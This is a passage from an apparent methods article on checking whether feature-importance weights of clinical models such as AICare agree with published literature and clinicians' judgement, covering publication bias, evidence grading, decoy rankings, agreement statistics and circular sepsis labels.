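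The attention models in the Korean diabetes study described earlier could pass a comparison with published research, even though they ranked walking, flu vaccination and home ownership highly but not fasting glucose. Walking is exercise, home ownership could stand for income, and vaccination could stand for age, so a determined researcher could probably find publications linking all three to diabetes. The missing glucose would go unnoticed because the usual procedure checks only the highly ranked features.

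Attention weights make it even easier to find a supporting study because they have no sign, so they don't show whether high or low values of a feature raise the risk. Diastolic pressure had a high weight in patients who died of cerebrovascular disease, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to diastolic pressure being a marker of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. They add that low diastolic pressure could indicate stiff arteries. The weight is consistent with both explanations, and it would also be consistent with a study that linked high pressure to these deaths.

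Publication bias makes supporting studies easier to find, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a positive result than a null one. Suppose that 20 research groups each test whether a certain blood test predicts death, and that it does not. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one group finds a significant link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If only positive results are published, a later search will find any significant finding but none of the null results.

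This can make the comparison much easier to pass. If 6 of AICare's 16 measurements really predicted death and 20 research groups had tested each of the other 10, about 6 of those 10 would have at least one published false positive. The literature would then appear to support 12 measurements, and the chance that it would support all of a randomly chosen top five would rise from 0.1 to 18 per cent.

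Nutrition research is a well-known example of how many associations a literature can accumulate. In *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?*, Schoenfeld and Ioannidis (2013) picked 50 common ingredients from cookbook recipes and found studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. Most of the individual studies reported that the food raised or lowered the risk, often on weak statistical evidence. If a model ranked foods at random as predictors of cancer, a reviewer could therefore still find published support for most of its list.

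Published support is probably even easier to find for laboratory tests than for foods. Severe illness disturbs many test results, so real but nonspecific associations with death are common. In AICare's data, for example, average albumin, blood pressure, creatinine, urea and haemoglobin were lower at visits in the last year of life.

### A comparison that a model could fail

A stricter comparison starts before anyone has seen the weights. For AICare, researchers could write one question for each of the 16 measurements, such as whether adults on peritoneal dialysis who have low albumin die sooner than those of the same age and diabetes status who have higher albumin. They would also choose the databases, search terms and dates, and publish the plan. Someone who does not know the ranking would then carry out all 16 searches with equal effort.

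The plan should specify which populations count and exclude earlier studies of the same patients, since these could repeat a peculiarity of the data. It should also require the direction of each association to match. For AICare, researchers would have to get the direction from SHAP or by changing a patient's values and recording how the predicted risk changes. Le and Ton inferred some directions from the percentage of each survey group that had a disease, which describes the survey and not necessarily what the networks learned.

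The evidence for each measurement then needs a grade. One possible scale would be:

| Grade | Evidence for the expected direction |
|---|---|
| 3 | A systematic review or several large studies of peritoneal dialysis patients, adjusted for other risk factors |
| 2 | One such study, or several studies of haemodialysis patients |
| 1 | Only studies of other populations, or only a biological explanation |
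| 0 | No relevant studies, or studies that found no link |
| −1 | Good studies that found the opposite |

Two people should grade the evidence independently and report how often they agreed. Without the lowest grade, contradictory studies would be left out of the results. A biological explanation earns only one point because people can come up with such an explanation for almost any result.

The final step is to compare the top-ranked measurements with the rest. Suppose six of the 16 measurements have a grade of 3, and AICare's top five include four of those six. A random ranking would do at least this well 3.6 per cent of the time. If a looser standard supported 12 of the 16, all five of the top measurements in a random ranking would have support 18 per cent of the time, so a complete match under that standard would be weaker evidence of a link between the ranking and the literature.

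Besides comparing the model's ranking with random rankings, researchers could repeat the randomisation test described earlier and check whether the ranking from a network with random parameters agrees with the literature as well as the trained network's does.

Comparing the lower-ranked features with the literature as well reveals known risk factors missing from the top ranks, in addition to matches. Smoking is a well-known cause of stroke but was not in Le and Ton's top three for stroke. There may be a good reason, such as overlap with another feature, but their procedure did not lead them to look for one.

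### Grading the literature automatically

Searching the literature for every feature takes time, but language models can now do much of the searching. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) describe CoDaS, a group of language-model agents that propose biomarkers, test them statistically and search for related publications. The team used CoDaS to find signs of depression and insulin resistance in data from smartwatches, phones and blood tests. A run on their largest dataset took about eight hours and cost an estimated $3.91 in model fees. At that price, researchers could afford to look up every feature in a model like AICare, including the unimportant ones.

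CoDaS' main results include a grade of prior evidence for 16 of the 17 candidates. Seven are "established", meaning that the association is known and has substantial support. Three are "supported", meaning that the underlying biology is established but this way of measuring it is new. Six are "emerging", meaning that the search found limited evidence for the specific association. The remaining candidate has a warning instead of a grade because its correlation was unstable.

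The middle grade improves on a simple match because it separates a feature from the concept it is meant to represent. On this scale, employment as a sign of age would get "supported" at most. But the scale has no grade for evidence against a candidate, so even the lowest grade is mildly encouraging. In a note, Kim and colleagues report that CoDaS found correlations between several blood-cell counts and insulin resistance, whereas the study that had collected the data reported no significant difference in standard blood counts between insulin-resistant and insulin-sensitive people. They suggest that their analysis had more statistical power, which may be right, but the scale has no way to record the disagreement.

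The grades also depend on what the search finds. Kim and colleagues describe the ratio of two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, as a known correlate of insulin resistance, but the ratio's grade is only "emerging". The grades are hard to check against human judgement because the 12 clinicians who classified the literature on the same candidates hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

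A bigger problem is that CoDaS searches the literature before it looks for biomarkers. It compiles a list of established predictors to guide its analysis, then checks the literature again for the candidates that pass the statistical tests. Some agreement between its candidates and the literature is therefore built in. In the depression data, its top candidate was variation in how long people sleep. Kim and colleagues say CoDaS recovered this known signal "without prior instruction", but also that clinical literature on sleep disturbance guided the search. An independent check would need one system to choose the features and another, with no access to the results, to grade the evidence.

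The candidate with the warning shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence for a finding. CoDaS found a correlation of −0.145 between a measure of incoming evening calls and symptoms of depression and anxiety, and explained it as social withdrawal. In held-out data the correlation was +0.435. The statistical check detected the reversal, but the explanation had sounded reasonable, and a language model could easily have explained the opposite result too.

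Researchers could test any automated grader by submitting each association twice, once as found and once with its direction reversed, along with some features that good studies have shown to be irrelevant. A useful grader would give clearly lower grades to the reversed associations and the irrelevant features. Researchers would still have to check the references by hand. Kim and colleagues advise independently confirming every reference that CoDaS retrieves, and one of their expert reviewers found incorrect citations in a report CoDaS had written, even though the system includes agents for verifying papers.

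## Comparing the weights with clinicians' judgement

Clinicians can check the weights from a single visit as well as a condition profile, whereas most published studies can only be used to check the profile. The strength of clinician review as a test depends largely on whether clinicians give their opinion before or after they see the model's ranking.

### Two ways of asking

In a rank-first design, clinicians read a patient's record and list the features they consider most important, and researchers then compare these lists with the model's weights. In a show-and-ask design, researchers show clinicians the weights and ask whether they make sense.

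*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes questions of both kinds. One team checked whether an explanation contained all the evidence that clinicians had mentioned as significant. A model can fail this check, but an explanation that listed every feature would pass. Another team asked clinicians whether a system with explanations would help them diagnose more accurately. Their answers show what they expect from the system but don't establish whether its explanations are correct.

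Showing clinicians the model's ranking and asking whether it makes sense encourages approval, because clinicians are good at explaining test results. If a model ranks albumin first for a dialysis patient, a nephrologist can point to malnutrition or inflammation. Excess fluid could explain a high rank for sodium, and the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm could explain one for potassium. Clinicians who see the ranking first don't have to say which tests they would choose, so they may not notice that they would have chosen different ones. Some may also approve out of politeness, especially if a researcher is sitting next to them.

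Clinicians may prefer to form their own view first. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from video recordings. Its developers at first gave clinicians only the prediction, to find out what explanations they would ask for. The developers had expected questions about the system's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to compare what the system had detected with their own observations. A later version showed which parts of a recording the system linked to higher risk, so that clinicians could watch those parts again and judge for themselves.

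When clinicians rank the inputs before seeing the model's weights, the question needs to state the outcome and the period. A nephrologist asked only for the most "important" results might name potassium because an abnormal level needs treatment today, while the model gives more weight to albumin because it predicts death within a year. Clinicians also need to work from the same record as the model, since someone who has met the patient knows things that the record leaves out. Even then, people cannot always report accurately which information they used.

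### Decoy rankings

Researchers can make show-and-ask more informative by including decoys, rankings from a deliberately faulty model. For AICare, they could train a second network after shuffling the recorded deaths among patients, so that the test results no longer predict them. They could also plant a shortcut in the training data and train a network that relies on it. Clinicians would then judge rankings from the real and faulty networks without knowing which was which. The decoys should list as many features as the real rankings and spread the percentages similarly, or clinicians might recognise them by their appearance.

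The useful result is the difference between the two approval rates:

discrimination = share of real rankings approved − share of decoys approved

If clinicians approve 80 per cent of the real rankings and 70 per cent of the decoys, the difference is 10 percentage points. Without decoys, the 80 per cent would have looked like strong support. Detecting a difference of this size with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold takes about 290 independent ratings of each kind. Sixteen clinicians who each judged ten rankings would provide 160 ratings in total, and ratings by the same person are not independent.

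A study that used only obviously wrong decoy rankings would overestimate how well clinicians can detect realistic faults. Most nephrologists would probably reject a ranking with white blood cell count first and albumin last, but fewer would object if albumin and potassium had swapped places.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, again after seeing the AI's recommended dose, and a third time after also seeing an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers replaced the real explanation with a faulty one by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the clinicians. They then compared how correct and faulty explanations affected the accuracy of the doses and the clinicians' confidence.

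This design measures whether explanations affect decisions, which is more useful than asking clinicians whether they like the explanations. However, experts had checked that none of the faulty explanations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. That probably made the faults easier to notice than those of a real model. The recommended dose also still came from the working model, so the experiment tested how clinicians respond to faulty explanations of a sound model, not whether they can detect a faulty model from its explanations.

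### Measuring agreement

A simple measure for rank-first studies is top-k overlap, the share of features that two lists of length k have in common:

top-k overlap = number of features on both lists / k

Two random lists can share features by chance. The hypergeometric formula from the literature comparison gives the probability of each overlap, with the clinician's list replacing the features that have published support. With AICare's 16 measurements, two random top-five lists share three or more features 14 per cent of the time. The 2026 models have more features, so the same overlap is less likely by chance.

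| Number of features | At least three of five shared by chance | At least four of five shared by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 33 | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| 66 | 0.2% | 0.003% |

Agreement above chance is still a low standard. If a model and a nephrologist both rank albumin near the top for almost everyone, their lists will overlap even if neither list reflects the individual patient. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's list for one patient with the clinician's list for another. If the overlap is as large as it is for the same patient, the agreement comes from what both rank highly for dialysis patients in general.

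Overlap also ignores the order of the features. Spearman's rank correlation takes it into account:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [N(N² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and N is the number of features. The value is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a clinician ranks five tests in the order albumin, creatinine, haemoglobin, potassium, sodium, and the model ranks them creatinine, albumin, haemoglobin, sodium, potassium. Four tests differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Only haemoglobin has the same position in both lists, so the share of exact matches, which Brankovic and colleagues call rank agreement, is 0.2.

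A correlation over all features gives the bottom of the ranking as much influence as the top. Clinicians rarely have a firm opinion on which test should be 13th and which 14th, and sparsemax ties many tests at a weight of zero. Top-k overlap is therefore often easier to interpret.

If clinicians rate rankings as sensible or not, researchers need a measure of how far the raters agree with one another. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

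κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two clinicians who each approve 80 per cent of rankings would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 76 per cent of the time, kappa is only 0.25 (0.08/0.32). Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but allows for several raters, missing answers and graded scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and 0.667 is a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

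The model's agreement with clinicians should also be judged against how much clinicians agree with each other. Suppose that any two nephrologists share an average of 2.5 of their top five tests for a patient. A model that shares an average of 2.4 with each nephrologist agrees with them about as closely as they agree with each other. If the nephrologists shared 4.5, the same 2.4 would be a poor result. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only the overlap between the model and one consensus list.

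### Experts who chose the features first

A study of pancreatic cancer treatment shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) used records of 181 patients to predict who received chemotherapy. A panel of oncologists rated each feature as highly relevant, relevant or barely relevant to the decision to give chemotherapy, and the researchers derived a second set of ratings from a widely used treatment guideline. They then compared both sets with the results of four methods of measuring feature importance.

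Two of the methods, permutation importance and SHAP, appeared earlier. Mean decrease in impurity, which applies to decision trees, measures how well splitting patients on a feature separates those with the outcome from those without it. LIME fits a simple linear model around one prediction and reads the importances from it. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues converted each method's results into the same three grades. They gave the grades 3, 2 and 1 points, with 0 for features that a method left out, and calculated the weighted Jaccard similarity:

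similarity = sum of the smaller of the two scores / sum of the larger of the two scores

The oncologists scored five features (age, cancer stage and three codes for the tumour, lymph nodes and metastases) 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3. SHAP's scores for XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, were 3, 3, 2, 1 and 2. The smaller of the two scores for each feature add up to 9 and the larger to 13, so the similarity is 9/13, or 0.69.

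The table gives the similarities to the oncologists' ratings for XGBoost. The last row shows the similarity for an uninformative list with every feature marked "relevant". That row is not in the paper but follows from its ratings.

| Compared with the oncologists' ratings | Five features | Fourteen features |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment guideline | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Mean decrease in impurity | 0.83 | 0.70 |
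| Permutation importance | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Every feature "relevant" | 0.75 | 0.77 |

With fourteen features, the uninformative list matches the oncologists' judgement more closely than any of the four methods does. The measure gives higher scores to explanations that spread importance over many features, which probably also helps explain why a single decision tree scored only 0.26 to 0.34 on the same set. The tree needs only a few features to reach a decision, and its score drops for each relevant feature it leaves out.

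The expert ratings have problems as well. Each feature has one rating for the whole panel, so readers cannot see how much the oncologists agreed. The ratings also appear in two versions that differ for four of the fourteen features. For example, the year of diagnosis is "highly relevant" in one version and "relevant" in the other. The published similarity of 0.82 between experts and guideline uses one version, and the other would give 0.71.

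Even the best models were right for only 66 per cent of the test patients. About 65 per cent of all the patients received chemotherapy, so predicting it for everyone would have been almost as accurate if the same share of test patients received it. Despite this poor accuracy, XGBoost's mean decrease in impurity reached a similarity of 0.83 with the oncologists' judgement on the five features.

Brankovic and colleagues compared the top features of their hospital readmission models with five predictors suggested by senior healthcare administrators. These were earlier inpatient stays, earlier emergency visits, age, an index of socioeconomic status, and whether the current stay was longer than a day. They counted one of the five among the regression model's top features, and at least three among the top features from both SHAP and Deep Taylor decomposition. They were surprised that regression,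 the method clinicians accept most readily, did worst.

Deep Taylor's list clearly includes three of the suggestions: earlier stays, emergency visits and age. SHAP's list includes earlier stays and length of stay, and seems to include a third only if a field for same-day planning counts. Researchers should therefore decide what counts as a match before they see the rankings.

Brankovic and colleagues compared the top features of the patient deterioration models with the signs that experienced clinicians recognise, which they list as consciousness, breathing, blood pressure, bedside activity and length of stay. They call the agreement reasonable but inconsistent across methods. These five categories cover most of the inputs, so nearly any top five features would have matched several of them.

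A pilot study in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) compared the top three features clinicians named for each patient with the top features from ten runs of LIME. For one patient whom both the clinicians and the model rated high-risk, the model highlighted angina, age and weight, which four clinicians had also named.

The model correctly classified several patients as low-risk whom most of the clinicians considered high-risk. For one of these patients, five clinicians ranked weight among the top three features, as the model did. For two others, the model ranked diabetes as a top feature, and three clinicians agreed in one case and six in the other. The clinicians and the model had picked the same features but reached opposite conclusions. This would count as agreement in a comparison of unsigned rankings, such as those from AICare's attention weights.

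Radiologists' annotations also allow a rank-first comparison, because the radiologists mark the abnormal areas without seeing the model's heatmap. *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026) compares such annotations with the feature importance of two kinds of image model. On chest X-rays, agreement was 94.72 per cent for a transformer, which uses attention, and 88.07 per cent for an older type of network. The transformer was also more accurate, and the authors conclude that attention is not misplaced. But its accuracy was only 77.4 per cent, so high agreement on the abnormal areas did not guarantee the right diagnosis.

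### Clinicians who rated what they saw

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, asked ten cardiologists and internists to rate the usefulness of several types of explanation of a heart-disease model from 1 to 5. Each clinician reviewed three patient cases with these explanations in a 30-minute session. A SHAP plot of the most important features across all patients had the highest average rating, 4.5. Counterfactual statements, such as how much a patient's predicted risk would fall if their cholesterol were lower, averaged 4.2, and LIME averaged 3.1.

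The clinicians agreed fairly well about which format was useful (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71), but nobody asked them to identify the important features themselves, and none of the explanations was a decoy. Their favourite plot was also global, not specific to any of the three patients. The reasons they gave for liking the counterfactuals are slightly worrying. One clinician said, "I can tell the patient what to change", but a change in the model's output doesn't show that the patient's actual risk would change.

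Kim and colleagues, who developed the CoDaS biomarker system, ran a more demanding review. Twelve physicians and physicians in training each assessed the same 17 candidate biomarkers, for a total of 204 reviews and about 25 hours of work. They rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including whether the association was genuine, whether it added anything to existing biomarkers, and whether they would act on it for a patient. The average rating was 3.69 for genuineness, but only 2.37 for added value and 2.34 for willingness to act. The team would have missed this difference if it had asked only whether the candidates made sense.

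The panel also assessed a control, the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol, which CoDaS had rejected because it was too closely related to the outcome. A careful reviewer should recognise the association as real but find it of little additional use, since doctors can already calculate the ratio from routine tests. The panel's average scores matched this expectation, at 4.83 for genuineness and 1.50 for added value. This shows that the clinicians distinguished the two questions, but not whether they would reject a false association, which a decoy would test.

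The clinicians' ratings of how genuine each finding was also correlated with CoDaS' own grades (0.67), which they had not seen. The ratings correlated more strongly with the size of each association (0.77), but the review page displayed that size, so clinicians may partly have been responding to the number. The lowest rating, 1.75, went to the unstable finding about evening calls, and reviewers from several specialties pointed out that its direction had reversed in the held-out data. They evidently had enough statistical information to notice this, but users of a list of importance weights usually would not have that information.

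The depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep, so some of its association with variable sleep, CoDaS' top candidate, may come from measuring the same thing twice. Only one of the twelve clinicians marked the finding down for this overlap, rating it 1 for genuineness, while the other eleven rated it 4 or 5. The panel's average was still 4.17, so reporting only the average would have left out the most useful comment.

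Kim and colleagues nevertheless treat the panel average as their main result, because individual ratings were inconsistent. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 across the seven questions, while the reliability of the average ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. Both can be true, because averaging over many people removes much of the individual variation. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

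k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

For twelve raters with an r of 0.4, this gives 0.89. The full panel can therefore rank candidates consistently, but the opinion of the one or two clinicians who typically confirm a model's findings is much less reliable.

### AICare's study with 16 clinicians

Zhu and colleagues tested the later version of AICare with 13 participants from nephrology and three from obstetrics, where the system predicts preterm birth. The participants ranged from medical students to chief physicians and included two nurses. Each assessed ten past cases from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the patient's record. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second. For each case, they estimated the risk on a four-point scale and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

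The researchers deliberately included cases that the model had got wrong, and told participants that it could make mistakes. AICare showed them a risk curve over time, a list of features with importance percentages, plots of the wider patient population, and advice written by a language model. The study tested these components together, so its results do not show what the importance weights contributed.

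| Measure | Participants | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5), all | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Confidence, seniors | 9 | 3.51 | 3.73 | 0.035 |
| Confidence, juniors | 7 | 3.00 | 3.69 | 0.073 |
| Accuracy, all at one hospital | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Accuracy, seniors | 5 | 56.0% | 80.0% | 0.253 |
| Accuracy, juniors | 3 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.580 |

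Confidence clearly rose, but the change in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy only for the eight nephrology participants at one hospital. Each had five cases, and the group's correct answers rose from 25 to 29 out of 40. The seniors' score rose from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the juniors' fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. A drop of two answers is too small to show that AICare harms juniors, but the results don't show that their extra confidence was justified either. The confidence figures also come from a larger group of juniors than the accuracy figures do.

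Zhu and colleagues also don't make clear who the juniors were. They define juniors as clinicians with five years of experience or less, but only one of the eight participants at this hospital fits that definition. The totals suggest that they also counted the two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years. If so, the comparison between seniors and juniors is partly one between doctors and nurses, who make different kinds of decisions.

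The description of the test cases has a similar inconsistency. On this hospital's ten cases, the model reportedly had 80 per cent accuracy, 66.7 per cent recall and 85.7 per cent specificity (the share of survivors it classified correctly). Those figures fit three deaths among the ten patients, but the list of selected cases shows five deaths for this hospital and three for the other nephrology department. If the 80 per cent figure is right, participants using AICare were slightly less accurate on average than the model alone.

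Participants reported a lower mental workload with AICare (41.6 out of 100, compared with 47.5) and gave it an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. One of the twelve statements in the trust questionnaire was that the explanations are "a faithful representation of its reasoning". Clinicians could not know whether this was true, because they could not remove a test from the inputs and see whether the prediction changed. Zhu and colleagues plan to let users change the inputs in a future version, which would allow this kind of simple check.

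In interviews, clinicians questioned some of the system's output. One chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a blood protein that doctors use to estimate kidney function, in a context where this contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that the model overemphasised uric acid, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. Another chief physician objected when the written advice mentioned a digestive disease that was marked as absent in the patient's record.

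Disagreeing with the model's ranking lowered one clinician's trust but made another, an attending nephrologist, curious. She usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, whereas AICare gave more weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium and is often raised in kidney failure. She said that this "opened up my thinking" and that such a difference would prompt her to look at the literature. Deciding whether a clinician's objection reveals a fault in the model takes further investigation.

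Zhu and colleagues describe the experts' behaviour as "adversarial verification", meaning that the experts tested the system's reasoning instead of accepting it. In screen recordings of twelve participants, seniors inspected points on the risk curve more often than juniors (an average of 2.13 compared with 0.60) and paged further through the feature list. With AICare, seniors took somewhat longer per case (132 seconds instead of 114), while juniors took less time (75 seconds instead of 111). The recordings include only three juniors, and looking at more of the screen doesn't prove a critical attitude. A chief physician said she used AICare to check whether her reasoning was consistent with the data, which could also lead someone to look mainly for confirmation.

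The study collected data for a rank-first comparison. After each case, participants ticked the features that had mattered most to their assessment. The 13 nephrology participants each assessed five patients without AICare, which should have produced 65 lists from people who had not seen the model's weights for those patients. Zhu and colleagues do not report how these lists compare with the weights. They could calculate the overlap for each patient and use the overlap between clinicians' lists as the benchmark.

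They could also compare the features that clinicians ticked with and without AICare. If clinicians chose the model's top features more often after seeing them, agreement in studies that show clinicians the model's features and then ask for their opinion would be partly due to the model's influence. This comparison is limited because the nephrology checklist has only 17 features, far fewer than the models use. Cystatin C, uric acid and parathyroid hormone are missing, so participants could add them only under "other".

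### Whether clinicians can detect a faulty model

Clinicians' stated opinions of a model may differ from how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still followed it. To test whether explanations help people notice a faulty model, researchers need to give people a faulty model and observe their decisions.

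In a randomised study in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written patient cases, some of them with help from a deliberately biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when clinicians saw the biased model's predictions with explanations, and that the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop shows that the explanations did too little to protect clinicians from the model's errors, but it does not show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy, because it combines their effect with that of the wrong predictions.

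A more recent mammography experiment had better results. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers manipulated the AI's output in some cases and measured how often radiologists made a wrong decision by following it. Heatmaps of the areas the model had focused on reduced this rate from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent among junior readers. With the heatmaps, senior readers still made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases, and readers overall did so in about one in five. The researchers suggest that some readers misunderstood the heatmaps or gave too much weight to the AI's confidence.

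Heatmaps may be easier to check than importance weights. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and see whether it contains a lesion. If AICare gives albumin 54 per cent of the weight, a nephrologist can confirm that albumin is low but has no comparable way to tell whether 54 per cent is too much. The mammography results are therefore encouraging for image models but may not apply to models that use laboratory tests.

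Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. A 2024 study described in RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* gave physicians correct or incorrect AI advice about chest X-rays, explained either by highlighting the relevant part of the image or by showing similar images from earlier cases. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that highlighting improved accuracy and made radiologists more receptive to the advice. Being more receptive helps users when the model is right but puts them at greater risk when it is wrong, so studies should report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

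Many studies can't address this question. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of imaging research, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7 per cent). In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw explanations, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

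Even a careful review of the weights would miss some faults. The 2023 version of AICare has no weight for age, so clinicians could not tell from the weights if the model relied on age too heavily. In the 2026 version, they could miss the same fault if the weight for age did not reflect how much the model relied on it.

Zhu and colleagues included wrong predictions, which allows a small test of whether clinicians notice errors, but the published accuracy figures combine these cases with the correctly predicted ones. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, two of the ten predictions would have been wrong. Eight participants would have made 16 assessments of those two cases, roughly half of them with AICare, which is too few to show whether the explanations helped.

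## What agreement establishes

Suppose AICare's weights passed every test described so far: they reflected what the network uses, a literature search planned in advance supported the top-ranked measurements, and nephrologists named the same measurements before seeing the ranking. The model could still predict badly at another hospital, and its treatment advice could still harm patients. The more often faulty models also agree with the literature and clinicians, the weaker this agreement is as evidence that the model is sound.

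### The case for comparing

The comparison is cheap. It requires no new patients and no years of follow-up, and developers can repeat it whenever they retrain a model.

Checking feature importances against the literature and clinicians' judgment is also a good way to catch gross errors. If someone had swapped the columns for albumin and white blood cell count before training, albumin's large weight would appear under white blood cell count, and most nephrologists would object at once. Someone who knows the tests can spot mixed-up units just as easily. Ma and colleagues give albumin in g/L in their tables, but in one patient's case history they report a fall from 32.9 to 24.5 mmol/L. An albumin of 32.9 mmol/L would mean more than two kilograms of protein in each litre of blood, so "mmol/L" must be a slip for "g/L". This slip affects only the case description, but a similar confusion between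 two hospitals' records could spoil a model.

The weights also give clinicians more specific things to dispute than a risk score alone would. In Zhu and colleagues' study, an obstetrician doubted how the system filled in missing values. The researchers say she could raise this doubt only because the interface showed which data the system depended on. A resident pointed out that the system had no data on oedema (swelling from excess fluid) or subtle changes in a patient's mental state.

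### How far agreement should change an opinion

Call a model sound if it relies on medically meaningful patterns that will hold for new patients. Let p be the probability that a model is sound before anyone makes the comparison. Let a be the share of sound models whose weights agree with medical knowledge, and b the share of unsound models whose weights agree. Bayes' rule then gives the probability after agreement:

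P(sound | agreement) = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

Suppose the prior probability that a model is sound is 0.7, and 90 per cent of sound models agree with the literature and clinicians. If 60 per cent of unsound models also agree, agreement raises the probability to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18), or 0.78. If only 20 per cent of them agree, it rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or 0.91. For a given prior, the size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the agreement rate among sound models divided by the rate among unsound ones.

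| Unsound models that agree | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.7 | Starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Nobody has measured a or b for AICare, but 60 per cent is a realistic value of b for a lenient comparison, because even a random ranking can largely match the literature about that often. An unsound model probably matches it more often than a random ranking does, because it usually learns some real associations despite its faults. Researchers could estimate b from the decoy networks described earlier.

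Clinicians' agreement adds less evidence than an independent check would, because clinicians learned medicine from much the same literature. If their agreement also had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and were independent of the literature, it would raise the probability from 0.78 to 0.84. If they approved every ranking that the literature supported, the probability would stay at 0.78.

The value of b also depends on the fault. Few models with swapped columns would pass, so agreement is strong evidence against that mistake. A badly calibrated model can have the same weights as a well-calibrated one, so the likelihood ratio for calibration is 1 and agreement is no evidence of good calibration.

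Unfaithful weights make b harder to estimate. If a model works in an implausible way and its explanation is also unfaithful, Wang and Wang mark the plausibility score "uncertain", so a bad model with a misleading explanation can pass the check.

### Outcome labels computed from the inputs

Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can have a fault that agreement conceals. Hospital databases rarely record when sepsis began, so researchers often derive the labels from other measurements. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues, 2019) describes models that then use the same measurements as inputs.

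One such label is for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, which older guidelines treat as the first stage on the way to severe sepsis. A patient qualifies by meeting at least two of four criteria:

- a heart rate above 90 beats per minute
- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- more than 20 breaths per minute
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre

A network given these four measurements can predict the label by reconstructing the rule, so the measurements will get high weights. Those weights will match the literature because the rule came from it. Schamoni and colleagues compare this to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw after weighing the riders on a beam balance, which relies on the same law.

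To provide independent labels, senior intensive-care physicians in Mannheim recorded daily whether each of 620 patients had sepsis, using their own judgement instead of strictly following the guidelines. Of these patients, 200 developed sepsis. Pairs of physicians agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), but their judgements agreed only weakly with labels computed from the records under the current definition of sepsis (kappa of 0.34). A model could predict the computed labels accurately, give high weights to all the textbook signs, and still often disagree with the physicians about who has sepsis. The physicians also saw the patients' test results, so their labels are not fully independent of the model's inputs, although no formula links the two.

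AICare's main outcome, death, avoids this problem because laboratory results don't determine whether a patient is recorded as dead. The heatmap by cause of death may not avoid it entirely. Ma and colleagues report that body weight is important for deaths from cachexia, and they find this reasonable because such patients lose weight. But doctors diagnose cachexia partly by weight loss, and AICare gives body weight more attention when it is low. Grouping patients by this diagnosis would therefore raise the average attention to body weight even if the network had learned nothing specific about cachexia.

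### When a clinician ordered the test

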